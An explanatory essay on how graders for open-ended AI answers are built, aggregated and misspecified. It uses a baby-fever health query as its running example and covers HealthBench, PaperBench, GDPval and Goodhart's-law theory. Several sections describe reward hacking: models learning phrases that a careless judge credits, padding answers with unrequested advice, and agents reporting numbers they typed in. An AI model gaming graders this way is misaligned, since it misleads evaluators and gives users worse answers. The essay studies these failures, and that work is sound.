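# Grading open-ended AI answers: how graders are built, gamed and misspecified

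## Graders, rubrics and the two ways a score can mislead

A grader scores an AI system's answers. It can be a person, a short program or a second language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use graders to compare models, catch faults before a release and train new models. When a question has one right answer, as in arithmetic, a line of code can grade the answer. But much of what people ask chatbots for is open-ended, such as advice, an explanation or a draft, and many different replies would serve them well. Scoring these replies usually requires a grading standard, a written description of what makes an answer good.

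"My baby has a fever" is a parent's message in HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI built to test models. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of what happens when developers train models against such grading standards, includes two models' replies to it. The right advice depends on the baby's age, which the parent left out. A fever in a baby under three months is much more likely to come from a serious infection than a fever in an older child, according to NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde's *Fever / High Temperature (Babies aged under 3 months)*. According to the NHS's *High temperature (fever) in children*, the parent of such a baby should call 111, Britain's line for urgent medical advice, at 38°C or more. Parents can usually look after an older child at home. So a good reply either asks the baby's age or gives separate advice for each case. The target quality,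 which a score should represent, is how well the reply serves this parent and this baby.

### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is exact match, a program that gives a point if the model's output is identical to a stored answer. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, recommends it for clear-cut categories, such as whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral. It fails on the fever message, where "Call 111 straight away if she is under three months old" and "Babies younger than 12 weeks need medical advice today" give much the same advice in different words. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the grader's task as deciding whether a reply belongs to the question's set of correct answers. Comparing strings works when that set has one member, but in ordinary language it holds too many paraphrases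 to list. Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem by supplying the options, but they test whether a model can recognise a good answer, while a parent with a feverish baby needs the model to write one.

Program tests suit code, because the grader can run the model's program and check whether the outputs are right. With prose, a simple program can check little beyond surface features. A test that looked for "111" in the fever reply would also pass "There is no need to call 111."

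In comparison with a reference answer, a language model receives the question, a known good answer and the new reply, and decides whether the two answers agree in meaning. Researchers call a language model used for grading a judge or, in some papers, a verifier. Chandak and colleagues argue that matching a reply to a reference is usually easier than deciding from scratch whether the reply is correct. One exception they give is drawing a graph that contains a cycle, where checking for the cycle can be simpler than working out whether the drawing is equivalent to a reference graph. The fever message presents a similar problem, because a reference that asks the baby's age is a poor standard for grading an equally good reply that covers both ages.

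A rubric breaks the grading standard into a list of requirements, called criteria, and the grader decides whether the reply meets each one. Two criteria written by physicians apply to the fever message. The first is that the reply should recommend care with enough urgency, without alarming the parent unduly or burying the referral in text. The second is that it should either ask for the missing facts or give conditional advice that covers the likely cases. Shan and Shao (2026) point out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that yes-or-no criteria are easy to add up but coarse. Free-text criticism carries more information but is hard to turn into a number.

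A grader can also read two replies and choose the better one. A rubric-free comparison, in which the grader does this without seeing the rubric, is useful as an outside check on the rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge reads each pair twice, once in each order, and a reply wins only if the judge picks it both times.

Lastly, a doctor could read the fever reply and give it one overall mark. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to building tests, calls human grading the gold standard and recommends it for calibrating judges. Human grading is slow and expensive, which limits how many answers it can cover.

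### From verdicts to a score

Each criterion in a rubric usually carries a weight, the number of points it is worth. The weight is negative when the criterion describes something an answer should avoid. Aggregation is the rule that turns the separate verdicts into one score. Suppose a doctor writes this rubric for the fever message, with medical content from the NHS page:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
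| Tells the parent to call 111 at once if the baby is under three months old and has a temperature of 38°C or more | +10 |
| Names at least three signs that call for an ambulance, such as a stiff neck or difficulty breathing | +8 |
| Advises plenty of fluids | +4 |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | +3 |
| Recommends aspirin | −10 |

A model replies: "How old is she? If she is under three months and her temperature is 38°C or higher, call 111 now. If she is older, offer plenty of fluids and check on her during the night."

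The usual formula divides the points for the criteria that the reply meets by the points available:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 otherwise. Only positive weights count toward the available points. The reply above meets the first and third criteria, so it earns 14 of 25 points, a score of 0.56. If it had also recommended aspirin, it would have earned 4 of 25, or 0.16. A reply that recommended only fluids and aspirin would score −0.24.

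According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), this weighted sum is the default, but its details vary in ways that change the scores, such as how negative scores are handled. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) averages the HealthBench scores of all conversations and sets the result to zero only if that average is negative. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets each negative answer score to zero before averaging. Two answers that score 0.56 and −0.24 average 0.16 under the first rule and 0.28 under the second.

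Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that also pays for every fault an answer avoids, and divides by all the weights with their signs ignored. The fever reply would then earn 24 of 35 points, or 0.69. A blank page would earn 0.29, for not recommending aspirin. (The two formulas agree when every weight is positive, as in their data.)

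A judge can also read the whole rubric and give a single score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) introduced the terms "implicit aggregation" for this method and "explicit aggregation" for the weighted sum.

Under a weighted sum, points earned on one criterion can make up for points lost on another. A second reply might name six signs that call for an ambulance, advise fluids and explain the thermometer, but never mention the baby's age. It would earn 15 of 25 points, or 0.60, and score higher than the first reply. But a parent whose six-week-old has a temperature of 38.5°C and none of the six signs could read it and stay at home.

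### Measuring a model and training one

Graders have two main uses. One is to measure a finished model by scoring its answers to a fixed set of questions, without changing the model. The other is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to each of many prompts and a grader scores every answer. The training program then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and repeats the process with new prompts.

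Training puts far more pressure on a grader than measurement does. The main runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lasted 300 rounds, with 64 prompts per round and eight replies to each prompt, so the judge scored about 154,000 replies per run. Suppose a judge wrongly credits an odd phrase that appears in one reply out of a thousand. The mistake hardly moves the average in a measurement, but in training it gives the reply with the phrase a better score than the other seven replies to the same prompt. The model is then adjusted to use the phrase more often, so the judge has more of it to reward in the next rounds. Mahmoud and colleagues warn for this reason that a rubric can become easier to exploit as training goes on.

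A rubric also awards the points for a criterion regardless of how hard it is to meet. A model trained on a great deal of health advice can easily add a reminder about fluids, while deciding correctly who needs urgent care takes clinical reasoning that it may lack. If both earn the same points, the score does not push training towards the harder one.

Researchers can't detect the training score's faults from the score alone, so they sometimes keep a set of criteria out of training and use these held-out criteria only to check whether a higher score means a better answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used the two physician criteria for the fever message this way.

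### Reliability and validity

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) apply the social science concepts of reliability and validity to judges. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent gradings of the same answer agree, and random error lowers it. Validity is how well the score reflects the target quality, and systematic error lowers it. A judge that passes the fever reply on Monday and fails it on Tuesday is unreliable. One cause is vague wording, such as the criterion "gives appropriate safety advice", which leaves each grader to decide what is appropriate. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict.

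A grader can be perfectly reliable and still not valid. For example, a program that scores health advice by its length gives the same reply the same score every time. The two replies to the fever message in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* were 10,890 and 5,277 characters long, so the program would always rank the longer one first. But the study's judge found that the longer reply met neither of the physicians' criteria and the shorter one met both.

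A grader can look reasonable and still have the same fault as one that scores by length. Repeating the grading will not expose the fault, because a consistent mistake produces consistent scores. Comparing its scores with other graders' helps only if those graders do not make the same mistake. Chehbouni and colleagues make this point about human ratings, noting that early studies defended judges by showing that their scores correlated with people's, even though those people had often worked from vague or inconsistent instructions.

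### Grader error, incomplete standards and gaming

A score can mislead in two ways. The first is grader error, where the standard is sound but the grader applies it wrongly. Suppose the short fever reply also contained the sentence "Watch for a stiff neck or trouble breathing." The doctor's rubric requires three signs, and the reply includes only two. A judge that credits the criterion anyway raises the score from 0.56 to 0.88. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted such mistakes into three groups. In the first, as here, the judge accepts part of a compound requirement. In the second, it credits something the reply only implies, as when it accepts "keep a close eye on a young baby" as an instruction to call 111. In the third, it accepts the right topic in place of the right claim. For example, "fevers in small babies can be serious" is true but doesn't tell the parent what to do. Judges also wrongly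 deny credit. A judge that rejected "under 12 weeks" because the rubric uses "under three months" would take ten points from a good answer.

The second way a score can mislead is through an incomplete standard, where the grader applies the standard correctly but the standard omits or misstates something that matters. The NHS page warns against giving ibuprofen to a baby under three months, but the doctor's rubric does not mention ibuprofen. A reply that scored 0.56 would keep that score if it also recommended ibuprofen for a baby of any age, even with a flawless judge. The weights can also be wrong. In the doctor's rubric, the items on when to call an ambulance, giving fluids and using a thermometer together outweigh the instruction to call 111, and few doctors would defend that ranking for a six-week-old.

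The two faults need different repairs. A better judge will catch that the reply named only two signs, but it will still miss the ibuprofen because no criterion covers it. Mahmoud and colleagues separate the faults with two comparisons. To find grader error, they give the same answers and rubric to the judge used in training and to a panel of three stronger judges, then look for criteria that the training judge credits and the panel rejects. To find gaps in the standard, they have strong judges compare two answers with and without the rubric. If the preference flips, the rubric is more likely to be at fault, but a flip alone isn't proof because judges without a rubric have biases of their own.

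Gaming means raising the score while the target quality stays the same or falls. Researchers call it reward hacking when training produces it. Gaming exploits grader error and incomplete standards, which are faults in the measurement whether or not any model exploits them. A model that learned to write "I have checked for all the warning signs" because a careless judge credits the sentence would be gaming a grader error. Shan and Shao describe this pattern, in which an answer satisfies the wording of a criterion but violates its intent. A model that learned to replace the short fever reply (0.56) with the one that never mentions age (0.60) would be gaming the standard, without any mistake by the judge.

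None of this requires an intention to cheat, since training makes whatever the grader rewards more common. The 10,890-character reply to "My baby has a fever" came from a model trained on a weighted sum of many small criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the reply's failure to that sum, because the model could earn points for advice nobody had asked for.

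## How published graders for open-ended answers were built

The message about the feverish baby comes from one of the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. OpenAI staff built two more tests of open-ended work that year. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. (An agent is a model that can run programs and work through many steps on its own.) *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave models tasks from 44 occupations and compared the results with the work of professionals.

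| | HealthBench | PaperBench | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work to grade | Replies in 5,000 health conversations | Attempts to reproduce 20 papers | Documents, spreadsheets, slides and other files for 220 tasks, from a full set of 1,320 |
| Written standard | 48,562 criteria, by OpenAI's count, from a group of 262 physicians | 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, arranged in 20 trees | None |
| Main grader | GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model | o3-mini, an OpenAI model | Professionals from the same occupation |

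The people who built a grader are the best source on what it cost and why they made each choice, and a working grader proves that building one is feasible. The builders' reports are much weaker evidence that the grader is valid, because a team can recruit good experts, review every criterion and test its judge carefully, and still reward something other than the target quality.

### Choosing the target quality and the tasks

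HealthBench grades replies to a broad range of health questions from patients and professionals. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI assigned each conversation to one of seven themes, such as emergency referrals or questions with missing facts, and each grading criterion to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. With these labels a developer can see, for example, that a model is accurate but often leaves things out.

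Starace and colleagues chose a narrower task, reproducing a paper's experimental results from scratch. Agents may browse the internet but may not use the original authors' code. They never see the rubric, so they have to work out from the paper what needs reproducing. When an agent finishes, the team copies its files to a clean machine and runs them again to tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

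GDPval's target is work as good as a professional's. People with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks, each with a request, any reference files and a finished piece of work. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and each went through at least three human reviews.

The choice of tasks affects the scores too. Starace's team dropped papers that needed several machines, closed models or new data from people, then wrote to 42 authors and kept the 20 papers whose authors agreed to help. GDPval leaves out work that depends on proprietary software, extensive tacit knowledge or talking to other people. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical test of 2,500 cases. The team discarded candidate cases on which leading models had scored above 50%, and the 11 models they then tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria. Because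 the team had removed the easier cases, those figures don't measure how well the models answer ordinary medical questions.

### Writing the criteria

For each paper in PaperBench, two research engineers drafted a rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors checked it over several rounds. The drafters started from a general requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, and split it into smaller ones. They stopped when an expert who knew the paper could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. Papers rarely contain every detail needed to replicate them, so the author's clarifications went into an addendum, which the agent also received.

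A rubric and its addendum took many tens of hours of labour over several weeks. The team also found it hard to train other people to write rubrics well enough. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same paper would have been equally valid. An agent's score therefore depends partly on which rubric the team wrote.

Zheng and colleagues ran a pilot to decide how many criteria each rubric needed. Rubrics with too few criteria missed the core of a case, and those with too many spread the score across minor details. Most cases needed between 28 and 32, so the team fixed the number at 30. About 42% of the criteria appear in only one case.

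Writing criteria for each question is slow but seems to help. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared human-written criteria at several levels of detail, measuring how often each kind led a judge to prefer a good reply over one that a model had written from randomly chosen rubrics. Criteria written for the specific question did best.

### Setting the weights

Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Ravichandran and colleagues, whose company makes a medical AI assistant, show the rubric for one of the harder conversations. In it, a clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia, a clotting disorder, is still bleeding into a joint despite treatment, and that the patient's blood pressure is falling. The company's assistant recommended fluids and more clotting factor but didn't tell the clinician to call for help.

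| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | No |

The reply earned −3 of 25 points, which the scoring program turns into zero. If it had opened with the call for help, it would have earned 17 points, or 0.68. The rubric has both a reward and a penalty tied to this advice, which together move the total by 20 points. The doctor's fever rubric in the previous section had no such penalty, so a reply could leave out the instruction to call 111 and still score 0.60. A −10 criterion for leaving it out would cut that score to 0.20.

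Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a stricter rule in *GAPS*, a test built around a lung cancer guideline. They sort the desirable parts of an answer into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have, and grade harmful errors on a separate scale. An answer that contains an error of the worst kind fails, whatever else it gets right. Zheng and colleagues instead give all 30 criteria equal weight, which they concede ignores how serious different mistakes are.

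PaperBench sets its weights inside a tree. The root is the replication of the whole paper, its branches are the main parts of that work, and the leaves are the small requirements that the judge marks 1 or 0. Each requirement has a weight relative to its siblings, the other requirements under the same parent. The weight reflects importance, which may have little to do with difficulty. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

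$$S(\text{parent}) = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, S(c)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Here $c$ runs over the children, and $w_c$ is the weight of each. Take a small invented tree with three branches:

| Branch | Weight | Leaves passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data are ready | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| The code implements the method | 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| The results match the paper | 2 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

If the leaves within each branch have equal weights, the root's score is (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ 6, or 0.50. A leaf's share of the total is the product of the shares along its path, so one matching result makes up 2/6 × 1/4, or one twelfth, of the total.

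In the tree, a branch keeps the same share of the score however many criteria it contains. If the drafters listed eight results instead of four, each would count half as much, and the branch would still carry a third of the total. In a flat list, doubling the number of criteria on a topic doubles its weight unless somebody lowers the points for each. The largest tree in PaperBench has 1,963 leaves, of which 1,815 check whether particular experiments ran. In a flat list with equal weights, those leaves would make up 92% of the score.

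A tree still lets points on some items make up for failures on others. Starace and colleagues gave credit for code that looks right, experiments that run and results that match, because they wanted scores to rise gradually as agents improve. An agent that matched none of the four results in the invented tree would still score 0.42. The method also assumes that passing every child means passing the parent. If the drafter forgets a child, that assumption fails without anyone noticing. The team says it cannot rule out loopholes in rubrics of this size.

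### Instructing the judge and checking it against experts

In PaperBench, the judge marks one leaf of the requirement tree at a time. It receives the paper, the addenda, the requirement, nearby requirements from the tree and the agent's files. When a submission is too long to read whole, as it often is, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ones. If the ranking misses the file that matters, the judge may reject good work. Grading one submission costs about $66, compared with $1,200 for a human expert, based on the team's estimate of 12 hours at $100 an hour.

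To choose a judge, the team graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared several models' grades with its own. It picked o3-mini as the most cost-effective. This comparison tests how well the judge applies the rubric, but not whether the rubric describes a good replication.

OpenAI ran a larger check on HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the data, which contain 60,896 physician verdicts on whether a reply met a criterion. All the verdicts concern 34 "consensus criteria", which recur across many conversations, so the check gives no direct evidence about how well GPT-4.1 applies the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

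Experts also disagree, and each team had to decide how to handle this. HealthBench usually has only two physicians on a case, so when they disagree there is no majority. In PaperBench, the original paper's author helps settle ambiguities in the rubric. In GDPval, three professionals grade each piece of work, and all their verdicts count towards the average.

Zheng and colleagues also calibrated their passing mark against experts. They asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases and had a separate group of physicians grade the answers, which met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria. The team set the threshold at ten. An answer that meets nine or fewer criteria earns nothing, one that meets ten earns one twenty-first of full credit, and each additional criterion adds another twenty-first.

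That average also gives reason to doubt the rubrics. Physicians who type answers for a study may leave out two thirds of what matters, or the rubrics may list a good deal that a competent answer doesn't need. The threshold doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Comparing work without a rubric

The professionals who graded GDPval received a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The team drew three samples from each model for every task and had three people grade each sample, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

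Without a rubric, nobody has to predict what a good answer will contain. Graders could consider structure, style, layout and relevance, which are hard to write as yes-or-no criteria. The scale also has no upper limit, because the team can replace the human work with a stronger baseline once models beat it.

The drawback is that the score doesn't show why graders preferred one piece of work to another. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% of its work judged better than or as good as the professional's. It did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. Each grader decided whether a neat layout should make up for a wrong figure. When two graders disagree, there are no written criteria to consult, so nobody can tell whether one of them made a mistake or they value different things. A win rate is also relative, so it doesn't measure how many of the winning documents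 were fit to send to a client.

Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written justifications to find some of the reasons for their choices. GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting, while the Claude, Gemini and Grok models lost most often because they didn't follow instructions. The team removed model names from the files, but the comparisons still weren't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

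Because expert grading is expensive, the team also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to imitate the professionals' comparisons. It agreed with the professionals about five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. The grader has no internet access, can run only Python and handles sounds other than speech poorly, so the team excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading. The team still recommends grading by human experts.

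Later users of GDPval have restored part of a written standard. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) regraded GDPval work with a judge that reads a rubric for each task before comparing the two candidates. *WorkFactory* (2026) includes the judge's instructions for GDPval-AA, a version of the test that a model grades. The instructions list correctness, completeness, usability, professional quality and faithfulness to the request. Such a list makes the judge less likely to overlook accuracy, but it doesn't specify how much weight accuracy should get relative to the other criteria.

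### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found reason to doubt that experts know what they want before they see any answers, which teams assume when they write a rubric in advance. They had built EvalGen, a program that helps developers make graders. The developer chooses criteria, which a model can suggest, and marks some outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then generates several checks for each criterion and keeps the one that best matches the developer's marks.

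Nine people who build products with language models tried it. Most used a task the researchers supplied, in which a model had to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and the other seven started with criteria.

Both groups revised their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They added new criteria, reinterpreted old ones and sometimes went back to change earlier grades. People need criteria to grade, but they work out their criteria by grading. One of the two participants who graded first said that grading had turned up rules missing from the task's instructions, and another participant wished that EvalGen had made everybody look at 20 outputs before starting.

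The same thing could easily happen with the fever rubric. A doctor may not think of ibuprofen until a reply recommends it for a six-week-old. Once the doctor adds a criterion, every reply graded earlier needs to be rechecked. A later model may also make a mistake that no earlier model made, and a rubric that worked well last year may not cover it.

The study was small. Its participants were volunteers who answered a Twitter post and had at most 40 minutes with the program, and the researchers did not test whether the revised criteria were better than the original ones. Physicians who write about cases from their own practice may change their minds less. But the finding is a good reason to grade a batch of real answers before settling on a standard, as Zheng and colleagues did when physicians graded three models' answers to each case by hand.

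Revising the criteria makes earlier and later scores incomparable unless somebody regrades the old answers. A developer who changes the criteria after seeing which model is ahead can also bias them towards that model, even unintentionally.

### Rubrics written by models

Expert rubrics are too expensive for many training runs, which can need tens of thousands of them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, therefore had models write the rubrics for about 110,000 questions on science, medicine, writing, instruction following and general chat. Their pipeline has three stages:

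1. A model drafts criteria from the question, a sample answer and a set of general principles. The sample answer is there because models that see only the question tend to write generic or irrelevant criteria.
2. Several models produce drafts, and a model merges them, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. This is meant to keep one model's blind spots out of the rubric.
3. A model studies two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional. "Is the code correct?" might become a check on whether the code handles an unusual input quickly enough.

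The third stage is meant to separate strong models from one another. Even Qwen3-235B, a strong model, averages only about 0.6 under the finished rubrics. But the pipeline could turn anything the best answers happen to contain into a requirement. Medical rubrics in the collection average more than 30 criteria, and a short reply that gives the right advice may meet few of them.

Chen and colleagues generate rubrics automatically with an agent that searches a clinical guideline and related evidence, writes a full answer, and extracts criteria with citations. A doctor can trace each criterion to its source, but the agent has less to work from when the evidence is thin. Shan and Shao also describe systems that keep rewriting their rubrics during training.

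In early 2025, Starace and colleagues found that leading models were good at summarising papers but could not write a reliable PaperBench rubric from start to finish. This does not conflict with the better results of Li and colleagues, who used newer models and much smaller tasks. Reviewing a long rubric written by a model is also hard work, which reduces the effort that automation saves.

Even limited human selection of criteria may improve a grader. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen, in which people choose the criteria, with SPADE, which is automatic. On a set of product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On medical transcripts, the two systems caught the same share of bad outputs, but EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five. The researchers both chose EvalGen's criteria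 and graded the outputs, which probably helped EvalGen.

The main evidence for RubricHub is that Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, scored 69.3 on HealthBench after Li and colleagues trained it on their rubrics, while GPT-5 scored 67.2. This shows that training on rubrics written without physicians can help a model meet criteria that physicians wrote. But HealthBench also uses a model to grade answers against rubrics. If both sets of rubrics reward long replies that cover every topic, a model can score higher on both without giving patients better advice.

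## What theory says about maximising an imperfect score

Four mathematical results from statistics, computer science and economics describe when raising a score improves the answers and when it doesn't. Each depends on assumptions that a real grader may not satisfy.

### Picking the top scorer

Suppose a developer asks a model for 100 replies to the fever message and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the reply's true quality plus an error that is independent of quality, so the grader is as likely to overrate a bad reply as a good one. Quality and error each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 points.

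On average, the winner will score about 35 points above the mean, but its quality will be only about 18 points above the mean. Half of its lead is error. In general, if $U$ is the score, $V$ the quality and $X$ the error, all measured from their means, then

$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, u$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$ are the variances of quality and error. With equal variances the fraction is one half. If the error's standard deviation were a third of the quality's, it would be 0.9.

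Under these assumptions, choosing from more replies still gets the developer a better one. The top-scoring of 10,000 replies would score about 54 points above the mean but be about 27 points better than average, so the developer would overestimate its quality.

This changes if very large errors are common enough. Suppose one reply in 100 gets more than 100 undeserved points, and one in 10,000 gets more than 1,000. Quality still has a standard deviation of 10, so hardly any reply is more than 40 points better than average. Among 10,000 replies, the largest error will usually exceed the second largest by hundreds of points. The reply with the largest error gets the highest score almost regardless of its quality, so the top-scoring reply is about as good as one picked at random.

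Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed, because the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected gain in quality shrinks to zero as the required score rises. If the errors are independent of quality and light-tailed enough, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

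Developers often try to limit the effect of a grader's errors by penalising a model for drifting from its starting behaviour. They measure the drift with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail when the grader's errors are heavy-tailed. A model could write a hugely overrated reply on rare occasions and otherwise behave as before. Its average score could then be arbitrarily high, with almost no penalty and no improvement in quality.

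They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, graders trained on people's choices between answers. They scored 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, though one set was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but the researchers could search only a tiny part of the possible text. A rubric score can't exceed 1, so its errors can't be unlimited, but a reply that recommends ibuprofen for a six-week-old could still get a perfect score.

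Independence is probably the weaker assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example of a judge that grades very good and very bad replies exactly but is erratic with ordinary ones. Quality has a standard deviation of 1. For replies within one standard deviation of the average, the judge's error has a standard deviation of 2 and averages zero at every level of quality. If a developer keeps every reply that scores at least 1, their average quality is 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the average to 0.34, because overrated ordinary replies now far outnumber excellent ones. As the threshold keeps rising, average quality approaches a limit of 1, whereas with independent errors it would keep improving. (Kwa and colleagues mistakenly give the limit as 0.) They suspect that some form of dependence explains why quality fell in earlier training experiments even though reward models appear to have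 light tails.

### Goodhart's law and its kinds

These are cases of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Researchers call the measure a proxy because it stands in for the real goal.

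David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four kinds, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise. The regressional kind arises whenever a proxy and a goal are imperfectly correlated. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get tall players, but not the best ones. The developer who picks the best of 100 replies has the same problem, and heavy-tailed errors make it worse. In the extremal kind, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. The erratic judge is an example, since a score of 1 is better evidence of quality than a score of 3. *Embedded Agency* notes that this kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

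In the causal kind, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Careful health replies may mention thermometers more often than careless ones, but adding a sentence about thermometers won't make a careless reply careful. In the adversarial kind, somebody exploits the proxy. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of the colonial government in Hanoi, which paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

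El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which maximising the proxy too far is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal.

### Proxies that are safe to maximise

Instead of estimating the average effect of maximising a proxy, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether it could ever make things worse. They compare policies, which are rules for how a system acts in each situation, possibly with some randomness. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders:

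$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Here $J$ is the average reward that a policy earns. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and lowers the quality.

Their first example is a robot that can clean or skip each of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The rooms matter equally to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is safe, because no change that raises the score can leave fewer rooms clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic alone above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. In this example, omitting rooms is safe only if the omitted rooms together matter no more than any single room included.

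Randomness makes safety much harder to achieve. Suppose a model can give three replies to the fever message, and a rubric has one criterion, which only the first reply meets:

| Reply | True quality | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the baby's age and gives the right advice for each case | 1 | 1 |
| Tells the parent to call 111 whatever the baby's age | 0.5 | 0 |
| Recommends only fluids and rest | 0 | 0 |

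If the model must always give the same reply, the rubric is safe, because it never ranks a worse reply above a better one. But language models usually generate replies with some randomness, and the rubric can then rank a worse model above a better one. A model that gives the first reply 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time has an average quality of 0.1 and an average score of 0.1. A model that always gives the second reply has a higher quality, 0.5, but a lower score, 0.

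The second reply is as good as an equal mixture of the best and worst replies, but the rubric scores it the same as the worst reply alone. A mixture that includes the best reply less than half the time, but more than never, is therefore worse than the second reply and still scores higher. The same reasoning applies to policies in general. To avoid every such reversal, the proxy and true quality would have to agree on the equivalent mixture for every policy, and then they would rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, the only proxies that never reverse the true order are those that reproduce it exactly or give every policy the same score.

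The result also holds if we consider only policies that already score well, or only those that are almost free of randomness, because both sets still contain a continuous range of small variations. For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always a safe proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on one line, as mixtures of the same two policies would.

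So a useful rubric could be safe for choosing among five finished models, though the theorem doesn't establish whether a particular rubric is. Training is riskier because it adjusts a model's probabilities by small amounts and can reach policies nobody listed in advance. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking the trained model before deploying it.

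Their definition is very strict, as they acknowledge. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the reverse order, even if the difference is tiny and training would never reach either policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with true reward under some base policy is hackable if maximising it produces a policy worse than the base.

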